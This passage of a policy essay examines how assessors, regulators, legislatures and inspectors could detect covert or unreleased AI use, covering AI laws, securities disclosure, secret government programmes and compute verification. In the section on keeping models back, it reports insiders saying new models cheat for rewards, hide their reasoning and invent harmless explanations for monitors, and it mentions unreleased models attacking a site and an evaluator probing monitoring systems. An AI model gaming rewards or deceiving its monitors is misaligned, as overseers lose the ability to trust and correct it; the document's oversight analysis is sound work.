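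Counting repetitions of one man's story as independent reports can greatly inflate a suspicion. Suppose the suspicion starts at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and one report has a likelihood ratio of only 2. Five reports from five independent people would multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the suspicion to 78 per cent. If all five reports repeat one man's story, together they should multiply the odds by 2 and raise the suspicion to 18 per cent.

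The analysts also misread satellite photographs. They saw more tanker trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites and took this as a sign of renewed production. According to the commission, the increase was partly due to satellites photographing those sites more often. An agency that starts watching an AI company's staff could likewise mistake odd behaviour that was there all along for something new.

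Some evidence pointed the other way. James Risen reports in *State of War* (2006) that in 2002 the CIA sent about 30 relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to ask the scientists about their work. All the relatives reported that the programmes had ended, but the agency disregarded their reports. The scientists might have been afraid to tell the truth, so this evidence was far from conclusive, but it deserved some weight.

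The analysts' suspicion was reasonable at first, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than outsiders had thought. But that experience also encouraged analysts to explain away evidence that did not fit their suspicion.

An assessor can avoid the mistake made with Curveball by tracing each report back to the original witness and counting witnesses instead of reports. AI makes this harder. Mulligan warns that a fabricator can use a language model to invent plausible details and supporting documents. Two fabricators who have never met might even tell matching stories about a secret laboratory because they asked similar models, and their agreement could look like confirmation.

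### How much silence is worth

If a search could have found something, finding nothing is at least some evidence that it isn't there. The inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no sign that the weapons programmes had resumed. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, liked to say that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and some American officials took the inspectors' results as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things.

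Suppose an agency has a 10 per cent suspicion of a hidden project, and its search would find a real one 60 per cent of the time in any year. The search finds nothing for two years. If the two years are independent, a real project would have escaped with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If there is no project, the search certainly finds nothing (ignoring false alarms). The remaining suspicion is:

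(0.10 × 0.16) ÷ (0.10 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.017, or 1.7 per cent

Two years without a finding have therefore removed most of the suspicion, assuming each year's search was independent. But searches often fail for the same reason each year. If the agency relies on an informant who works in the wrong building, a second year of his reports adds no evidence, and the suspicion falls only to about 4 per cent.

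Finding nothing is much weaker evidence against a secret project when the search was unlikely to detect one. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that by 1951 more than 600,000 people, including miners in Eastern Europe, were working on the Soviet nuclear project in some way. Yet he writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the first test in August 1953. If a search has only a 5 per cent chance of success each year, three years of finding nothing reduce the estimated probability that a project exists from 10 per cent to 8.7 per cent. A project with four staff and a large number of AI systems could be just as hard to find through its people.

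The 60 per cent figure is therefore the one to question, and an agency can partly test it against projects that were once secret. It could check whether its staff had noticed any sign of Anthropic's Model 2 before the company disclosed it in August 2026, then do the same for other projects. If they had noticed three out of ten, 30 per cent would be a better estimate than 60, and two years without any sign would reduce a 10 per cent suspicion to about 5 per cent. Even 30 per cent may be too high, because the test includes only projects that eventually became public.

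## Overseeing what companies do with unreleased systems

A regulator can order a company to hand over records that an outside investigator would have to piece together from hiring and publications. Its power to do this for a model the company never releases depends on the wording of a few recent laws. Legislators borrowed much of that wording from product safety law, but a company that uses a model only internally isn't selling a product.

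### Laws that reach inside a company

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a model during training, but only if the company means to place it on the EU market.

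Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Those that sign it write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general terms how they manage risk, and a detailed Model Report on each model they place on the market.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly mention internal use, and require the largest developers to send a state office confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their own models. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as AI help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

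| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁵ operations in training, and a model "placed on the market" | Over 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million a year | Much like SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Reports | Framework, Model Report, serious incidents | Public framework, summaries of internal risk, safety incidents | The same, plus registration of the developer |
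| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Timing | Incidents within 2 to 15 days; new Model Report after material changes | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours |
| Checks | AI Office can demand documents and test models | No independent check | No independent check |
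| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 lets a developer replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule if it tells the state.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million. California can seek much less, at most $1 million per violation.

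An assessor should also check whether the duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin before release, who receives the reports and whether any outsider verifies them.

### Does the EU Act cover purely internal use?

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering AI that a company uses only internally. It leans towards the view that the Act does cover it, but accepts that the question remains open. The dispute arises because the Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model together with the software that makes it useful, such as a chat window or a connection to the company's files. The Act covers a system when someone "puts it into service", which it defines to include supplying the system for one's own use in the EU. But it covers a general-purpose model only when someone "places it on the market".

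Opponents of coverage can argue that legislators would have written "put into service" for models too if they had wanted to regulate models used only inside a company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. And in ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself hasn't placed it on the market.

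Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Model weights alone are of little use to staff, so this would cover nearly every model that staff use internally. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading is odd because the Act would then apply to a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but exempt its strongest ones.

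Recital 97 contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Frontier developers probably can't use it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exception to models without systemic risk. The later FAQ is less clear, since it describes when internal use counts as placing a model on the market without treating systemic-risk models differently. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Judges use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but not to override them.

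A company that had built an AI system for scientific discovery might also try to rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exception narrowly and uses the EU's chemicals regulation to explain what it might cover. That regulation treats work as scientific research if it happens under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. It puts work to develop or scale up a product in a different category.

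By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study how AI deceives people would be exempt, but a model that helps build the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. Pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a company may turn an abstract finding into a product years later.

Where a model is used could matter more than any of this. If an American company lets only its American staff use a model, it may not be supplying anything "in the Union". The Act can still apply when people in the EU use a foreign system's output, for example when engineers in Paris receive research it produced in California. But this rule concerns systems, and most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to listed uses such as recruitment.

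The text seems to favour covering a frontier model when staff in Europe use it, but the Commission has a much weaker case against a company that keeps both the model and its output outside Europe.

### Why a company can comply and still reveal little

Kwon and Casper examined these laws as of January 2026, along with a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three gaps.

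One problem is unclear scope. Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company could describe months of daily use by a small team as testing.

The laws also assume a finished product, while an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the system can do much more, but no single change was large enough for the company to call it material. The company makes that judgement itself under both the EU code and the state laws. Reporting every three months doesn't solve the problem, because a company could start using a model internally and release it between two summaries. According to Pistillo, METR found in early 2026 that companies'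 best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

The last gap is that regulators lack information. State regulators receive summaries without the test results behind them, so they have to trust the company's description. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first need to know which company to ask. New York's regulator will have a register of frontier developers, but it won't list the models they run.

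Kwon and Casper say that for purely internal systems, the EU would see mainly the company's general framework, because a company owes a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. Yet they also accept Pistillo's argument that putting an internal system into service counts as placing it on the market. If that argument holds, the company owes a Model Report for internal systems too, and the EU would see more than they suggest. Much of what the EU can see inside companies therefore depends on this argument, which rests on one paragraph of a preamble.

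One option is to base a company's duties on what an unreleased system does, such as work the company relies on, regardless of what the company calls the system. A limit on the total compute used to run a model would be easier for a regulator to check, but it would catch some harmless use that takes a lot of compute and miss some dangerous use that takes little.

### What developers could disclose

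Charnock and colleagues proposed in April 2026 what a useful report on internal models should contain:

- **Capabilities:** how the models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of internal computing they take up.
- **Usage:** what tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and how many of the changes to the training process an expert reviews.
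- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors them, and how hard it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- **Governance:** which uses it forbids, who has access, and how staff can report problems.

Someone looking for a hidden lead would learn most from a broad statement of how far a company's internal models differ in ability from its public ones. Charnock and colleagues list this among the four items companies should disclose first. They want a new report after any significant change in use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. When little has changed, the report could be short.

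Companies can reasonably object that such reports would reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues propose leaving sensitive details out of public reports and requiring outside evaluators who see those details to sign confidentiality agreements. A company could also delay publishing how a new model relates to its others, so that rivals don't find out long before release. Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. OpenAI has said its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to find faults in the training of later versions of Codex.

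Disclosure could also speed up a race. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing from customers to its own research, its rivals may do the same. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish rougher figures, or give the sensitive ones only to regulators. This seems a fair compromise, but it would hide from the public one of the clearest signs of a growing lead. Secrecy can speed up a race too, because rivals may overestimate a silent company's lead.

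Charnock and colleagues admit that a report is hard to verify without access to the models. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written statement can embarrass them later. This argument is less convincing for covert use, because a company with a profitable secret gains a great deal by leaving it out of the report. A written record is also only useful if someone can compare it with the facts.

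### An invented company under each law

Suppose a Californian company called Larkfield sells an AI model and earns $2 billion a year. It has trained a much stronger model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and told no one outside the company. Its chemists use the stronger model to design drugs, and its New York office uses it to trade shares. Larkfield obeys the law but volunteers no information.

| Rules | What they would reveal | What could stay hidden |
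|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Perhaps nothing, if the model stays out of Europe. Otherwise a Model Report on its abilities and uses, for the AI Office only | The molecules and the trades |
| SB 53 | To the state, a summary of catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical weapons | The trading, the profits and the molecules |
| RAISE Act | That Larkfield is a frontier developer, and a similar summary | The same |
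| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | That an internal model is well ahead of the public one, and what kinds of work it does | Details that Larkfield gives only to a regulator |

The state laws work as intended here, because a model that designs drugs might also help design poisons, and the state should know about that risk. But using a model to trade shares doesn't endanger lives, so it doesn't belong in a summary of catastrophic risks. The EU code comes closest to requiring the company to disclose the trading, since a Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it.

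If the EU Act applies, Larkfield could not rely on the exception for scientific research, because it trained a general model and used it to trade shares.

The voluntary proposal also has a loophole, because it covers only models used for listed AI development tasks. Larkfield would have to report on its model only if staff also used it for a listed task, such as writing training code. They almost certainly would, but a legislator who wants to find covert use should drop the list and require companies to state the purposes of every model above a certain size.

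Other regulators would see only part of what Larkfield does. The US Food and Drug Administration must review a new drug before Larkfield tests it on people, but the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI does not cover drug discovery, so it would examine the molecule without needing to know what had designed it.

### What investors are entitled to know

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, which made it subject to the disclosure rules for listed companies. American law does not require a listed company to reveal everything important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it confirmed that complete silence does not breach the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can.

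If Larkfield listed its shares, it could therefore stay silent about its unreleased model in many situations, but it could not tell investors that the model on sale was its best.

Listed companies must describe their business, their main risks, and known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results. Their accounts must include trading profits. If Larkfield made half its money from trading shares, investors would see the income and could ask where it came from. Investors with at least $100 million in US-listed shares must also publish their holdings after each quarter, though not their reasons for buying.

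The duty to disclose generally covers material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect. Suppose a secret drug has a 5 per cent chance of adding $40 billion to a company's value. Its expected value is $2 billion, which is 20 per cent of a company worth $10 billion but 0.2 per cent of one worth $1 trillion. The largest companies can therefore keep larger secrets without misleading their shareholders.

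Trading on a model's analysis of public information is also legal. That would change if Larkfield took the information from its customers' confidential conversations with its AI, or if an employee who knew of a secret discovery bought shares for himself. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, who worked for a drug company, liable for insider trading because he had used confidential news about his employer to bet on the shares of a similar company.

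Securities law protects investors, so it requires a company to disclose a hidden model only when the model matters to the share price. The statements it requires are still useful to an assessor because executives can face penalties for falsifying them.

### Promises that no law enforces

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can watch its systems before release. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

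An evaluator can achieve a lot in a short visit. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator who stayed for a year could see how the company's use of a model changed from week to week.

But a company that invites evaluators decides what they see, and can ask them to leave. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. Safety evaluators look for dangerous behaviour, so they might test Larkfield's model for months without asking who was making money from it. To find covert use, they would need a full list of models, records of who used them, and the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

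On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, though President Trump called it morally binding. Its value will depend largely on whether the auditors can examine unreleased models and whether anyone outside the company reads their reports.

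OpenAI's release of pretraining data in November 2026 has a different weakness. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of material. Information about this stage may help outsiders judge how strong a model could become, but it doesn't show what staff later use the model for. OpenAI also chose what to release and can stop at any time.

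### Protection for employees who report

An employee may be the only person who knows about covert use and is willing to reveal it. SB 53 prohibits companies from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must give anyone who uses the channel monthly updates on the investigation.

This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At Larkfield, it would cover a safety researcher but not a trader or chemist. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. Since August 2026, it has protected workers in many kinds of jobs who report breaches of the AI Act.

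Going public gave Anthropic's employees more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and a federal rule bars companies from using non-disclosure agreements to block reports to the securities regulator. Under these rules, a Larkfield trader could safely report that executives had lied to investors about the source of the profits. If the executives had said nothing about the source, the trader might have nothing illegal to report.

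### The case for keeping a model back

A company may have good reasons not to release a model. The employees who spoke to Mills said the newest models cheat to earn rewards in training, and sometimes hide their reasoning or invent harmless explanations for the people monitoring them. If a developer can't control a model on its own computers, selling access to millions of people would be reckless. Some insiders would offer the public only narrower products for fields such as science and mathematics. Holding a model back can also protect others for a time, as when Anthropic gave software makers a head start through Project Glasswing.

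Nick Bostrom gave a more general argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, because new knowledge spreads faster and more people can use it. He was more worried about the period when advanced AI arrives. For example, a leading company that is three months ahead can spend two months on a safety test and stay in front. If it has published its methods and its lead has shrunk to one month, the same test would put it behind, so it may skip the test.

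Bostrom thought that sharing source code and scientific methods could make a race between AI developers closer, and that openness about capabilities might too. Openness about safety measures and goals seemed beneficial to him. He also saw that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself.

His argument gives Larkfield a respectable reason to keep its weights and training methods secret, but not to hide what the model is for. A regulator can learn that Larkfield trades shares with an unreleased model without learning how to build one.

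An AI model can harm people outside a company even if the company hasn't released it. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The public was exposed to the danger without being able to use or study the models.

### Telling caution from concealment

A company's stated reason for withholding a model proves little on its own, so an assessor should look for evidence that a deceptive company would find difficult or expensive to produce.

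If a model is too dangerous to release to customers, the company should also restrict its use by staff. It should be able to show who has access, what it forbids them to do and how it monitors them. If thousands of staff can use the model freely, the company must have some other reason for withholding it.

The dates on a company's records can also help show whether it withheld a model out of caution. A cautious company will probably have written down its concerns before it decided to withhold the model, and said what would have to change before a release. If the company wrote its first risk assessment a week after a journalist called, the assessment deserves much less weight. The assessor should also ask whether the company gave the board, the regulator and the investors the same reason.

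Computing records are harder to explain away. Suppose Larkfield's unreleased model used 10 million chip-hours last month, and the company attributes 2 million to safety tests, 4 million to AI research and 1 million to drug design. An evaluator can ask which teams used the other 3 million. But a trading desk might need only a few thousand chip-hours, too few to notice in rounded totals, so the evaluator should also see which accounts used the model, including those with small totals. A disorganised company could fail this check without hiding anything, so missing records justify more questions rather than an accusation.

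A company can sincerely fear releasing a model and still use it covertly. Larkfield's executives might believe, with test results to prove it, that their model is too dangerous for the public, while their New York office trades with it every morning. An assessor who accepts their reason for withholding the model should still ask what they are using it for.

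## Verifying and overseeing government programmes

Larkfield's regulators could at least ask the company for its records. But a government's own secret AI programme usually falls outside the laws those regulators enforce, and the officials who run it can decide who may know about it.

A country that runs a covert AI programme needs to keep it under control, and other countries may want to check that the country is keeping its promises to them. These are separate tasks. A parliament can summon ministers, cut budgets and change the law, but its members may not mind a programme that threatens only foreigners. Foreign governments care a great deal about such a programme but lack those powers over it.

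### Why the EU's AI law leaves out soldiers and spies

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. Recital 24 justifies it partly by the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and partly by the international law that already applies to defence.

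The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to a system that a defence ministry commissions and uses only to design armour, but if the contractor also sells the system to car makers, the Act applies to that use. However, a regulator can act on a programme's commercial use only after learning about it.

According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of talks, and it conflicts with earlier rulings by EU judges. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments requiring phone companies to keep customers' data could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security. A future ruling might therefore narrow the exemption. Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. A system that looks for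 terrorists could fall under either.

### Classified results and secret patents

Officials classify information when they judge that releasing it would damage national security. In the United States, President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred them from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and from classifying basic research with no clear link to national security. Under those rules, officials could easily justify classifying a new alloy for jet engines, but would struggle to justify classifying a theorem about prime numbers unless it helped to break codes. The weakness of these rules is that the people who might be embarrassed by a disclosure are often the first to decide whether to classify the information.

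The US government's secrecy orders on patent applications apply even to inventions it neither owns nor paid for. According to the Federal Register (2025), the patent office must issue an order and withhold the patent whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security. An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can go to prison for up to two years.

The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 secrecy orders in force in autumn 2017, most of which the government renews every year. Of the 132 new orders that year, 39 were "John Doe" orders on private inventors. A weaker source, the online programme *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. The orders can last for decades. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether anyone had patented the inventions released in 2018, the patent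 office had no record of it.

Suppose Larkfield's unreleased model designs a coating that absorbs radar, and Larkfield applies for a patent. The government could order the company to keep the coating secret, and could use the coating itself. To outsiders, Larkfield would seem to be hiding a discovery for its own benefit. An assessor who finds a company silent in this way should therefore ask, through someone with a security clearance, whether it is under a secrecy order. A company that never applies for a patent avoids the patent secrecy system.

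### What legislators and inspectors general can do

In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman was investigating wasteful war spending and began to ask about a huge plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned to say that it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. The plant was for making plutonium, but Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

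His committee had found its lead by tracing spending, which is still one of a legislature's best methods, but it had no way to continue the inquiry in secret. Congress created one in the 1970s, after learning of abuses by the CIA and FBI. Its permanent intelligence committees hold closed hearings, read classified documents and can refuse to fund a programme. Intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed".

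The committees depend heavily on what the agencies tell them, and members cannot discuss that information with most outside experts or even most colleagues. For the most sensitive covert operations, the US president may limit notification to eight congressional leaders. In Britain, ministers can withhold some sensitive information from Parliament's intelligence committee.

A determined committee can still learn a lot. The US Senate's intelligence committee spent years investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners after 2001, and its staff had access to more than six million pages of documents. During the dispute that followed, CIA employees improperly searched computers that the staff were using, as the agency's own inspector general confirmed in 2014. If a secret AI advantage lasted eight months, an inquiry that slow could do little more than establish afterwards who had used it and how.

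Inspectors general work inside agencies to find waste and lawbreaking. They can demand records and hear complaints from staff, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. The heads of the CIA and the Defense Department can stop some investigations on national security grounds, but must explain why to Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. In September 2025, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

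### Judging classified science without scientists

Few of these overseers are scientists. They can check whether a programme has overspent or broken the law, but may not be able to tell whether its AI has found a better way to detect submarines.

For more than twenty years American intelligence agencies paid for research into psychic spying. In 1995 the CIA asked an outside body, the American Institutes for Research, to evaluate this work. The evaluation's two main experts, the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman, disagreed about whether the laboratory results showed a real effect. But the evaluation found that the psychics had never produced information that guided an intelligence operation, and this was enough to end the programme.

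An overseer can take the same approach to AI and test whether a discovery works without establishing why it works. For the submarine detector, a naval laboratory outside the programme could prepare 40 sound recordings, each with an even chance of containing a submarine, and keep the answers sealed. If the detector gets at least 30 right, the result is unlikely to be luck, because guessing would do that well only about once in 900 tries. The laboratory should also run the navy's existing detector on the same recordings to see whether the new one is better.

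Overseers find it harder to test a claimed result when it is a prediction about a future war or a weapon nobody can safely try. They then need experts with security clearances. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, began advising the US government on secret matters in 1960. Such advisers often depend on the departments they judge. The Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, and another agency then stepped in. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A legislature that expects secret AI programmes would benefit from employing a few cleared scientists of its own.

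### The case for a secret national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that the United States may need to develop its most powerful AI under strict security. It focuses on superintelligence, which it defines as AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists.

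Harris and Harris think Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, any advance at those companies may soon be available to China, and the United States has no lead. American agencies, unlike Chinese ones, do not spy on American companies, so China might learn of an advance at OpenAI before the US government does. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States must secure its research before speeding it up. Secure data centres take years to build, so they want the work to begin before anyone is sure that superintelligence is coming.

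Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and some passages are blacked out, so readers cannot check how far the spying has gone. Still, the risk of theft is a good reason for a government to guard a powerful model closely.

They don't believe the project itself could stay hidden, and everyone they asked agreed that it would use too much energy to conceal from adversaries. Secrecy would protect the model, the methods and the discoveries. This weakens the case for keeping the project secret from legislators, who could debate its existence, purpose and approximate cost in public without revealing much that China could not already see.

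Harris and Harris acknowledge that good security creates a problem of command, because it requires a small group and automated research could make that group even smaller. One researcher told them that OpenAI's innermost circle might eventually be a single person. Someone at a computer could then launch a devastating cyberattack without anyone else approving it or knowing about it.

Harris and Harris suggest learning from the control of nuclear weapons, where several people take part in a decision. But they acknowledge that a nuclear officer decides little more than where to aim and whether to fire, whereas a person can ask an AI system for almost anything. Two officers cannot usefully approve every question. Harris and Harris leave open which decisions should need joint approval, how many people should give it, and how to remove a leader who has been bribed or threatened.

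Their firmer proposals include never letting anyone use a highly persuasive model alone and protecting staff who report problems. They also want overseers to talk directly and constantly to the researchers. Both officials and researchers had complained to them that AI companies' policy teams filter what the government hears.

Harris and Harris argue that an American project would be less likely than a Chinese one to put unlimited power in one person's hands, but that is true only if somebody designs controls for the project in time and the people in charge obey them. They also report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, because the United States could not verify that either country was keeping its word.

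### How one country could check another's computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how such checks could work. They cover only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced AI chips running for several months. A country first declares its large groups of chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have four questions to answer:

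1. Did the chips really do the declared work?
2. Did that work obey the rules? For example, did a new model pass the agreed safety tests?
3. Did chips in the known data centres do any large undeclared jobs?
4. Does the country have large undeclared facilities, or many chips scattered among small ones?

Violators will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching each of the first three kinds but only a 30 per cent chance of finding an undeclared facility, the whole system is only about 30 per cent reliable.

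Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run and compare the results with those reported. If 3 per cent of the parts were falsely reported, 100 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. This assumes that repeating a falsely reported part always exposes it, but researchers have not yet ruled out forgeries that would pass this check.

The third question is partly a matter of accounting. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its owner declares 60 million, but power sensors suggest the chips ran for 68 million, give or take 3 million, then at least 5 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. A gap of only 3 million could be measurement error, but 3 million chip-hours is enough to keep more than 4,000 chips busy all month.

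No government will hand a rival its best model to inspect. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, propose a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. It would work roughly as follows:

1. When the inspected country trains a model, equipment in its data centre produces a short code from the model and the training data. Changing either would change the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the model.
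2. The inspectors keep the code.
3. Later, the country sends the model and data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
4. Computers there calculate the code again. If it matches, the country has sent the same model and data.
5. The computers run the agreed tests and release only the results, perhaps just a yes or no.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. If one layer fails, another may still detect cheating.

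| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a signed record of what they have run | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs new devices, and the best versions need redesigned network hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use and other signs of work | Needs sensors, secure computers and better tests |
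| Whistleblower programmes | Staff tell inspectors about violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Already in use |

Satellite images and power records would only supplement these layers.

### What could work now and what would take years

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but Baker and colleagues don't know how well these methods would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and monitors them. Large projects do have many potential witnesses. For example, OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on a Gemini model.

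Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and owners would have to replace the old ones. They judge that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

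The estimate of several months seems too short for anything beyond a trial. Baker and colleagues, who give no dates, warn that precise checks could require millions of devices, one for every AI chip. Both groups published in July 2025 and agree that verification is possible with enough work. Their agreement carries less weight because Miles Brundage contributed to both reports, and Aaron Scher, whose lists of detection methods were discussed earlier, contributed to the Oxford one.

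Some of the technology already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute has trialled private safety tests with Anthropic, using chips with "confidential computing", which keeps data secret while a computer processes it. But such security features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security feature that had a high security rating. A feature that protects a company from ordinary thieves may not stop a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

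### Why a discovery is harder to limit than a chip

Inspectors can count large collections of AI chips, but training data and algorithms fit on a small drive. A discovery may fit on a sheet of paper, and a person can memorise it.

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. To check this, inspectors have to find the chips and add up the operations they performed, but they don't need to know the purpose of the work. If the countries also agree not to use AI to look for flaws in each other's software, inspectors would have to read the questions that each country's intelligence agencies put to their models, which no agency would permit. Even then, an agency could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was looking for flaws in programs its own government uses, since both countries probably run the same operating systems.

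The scale is also too small. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so it used far less computing power than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

Inspectors could instead watch for results, such as a sudden improvement in a rival's submarines. But Baker and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell quickly whether an advance came from ordinary research, permitted AI or forbidden AI. By the time inspectors see the advance, the country may already have used it.

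A limit on compute therefore controls discoveries only indirectly, by restricting how capable the models can become. It also weakens as training methods improve. Baker and colleagues see such limits as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread, and do not expect the limits to hold indefinitely.

### A treaty that nobody could check

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows that a country can break an agreement to limit research when other countries cannot inspect that research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons, but allowed work for peaceful and protective purposes. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

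The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. By 1974 it had created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. Biopreparat did some of that work, but many of its scientists developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that it had more than 30,000 employees at its peak.

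In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not visit the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the secret programme. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied everything. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

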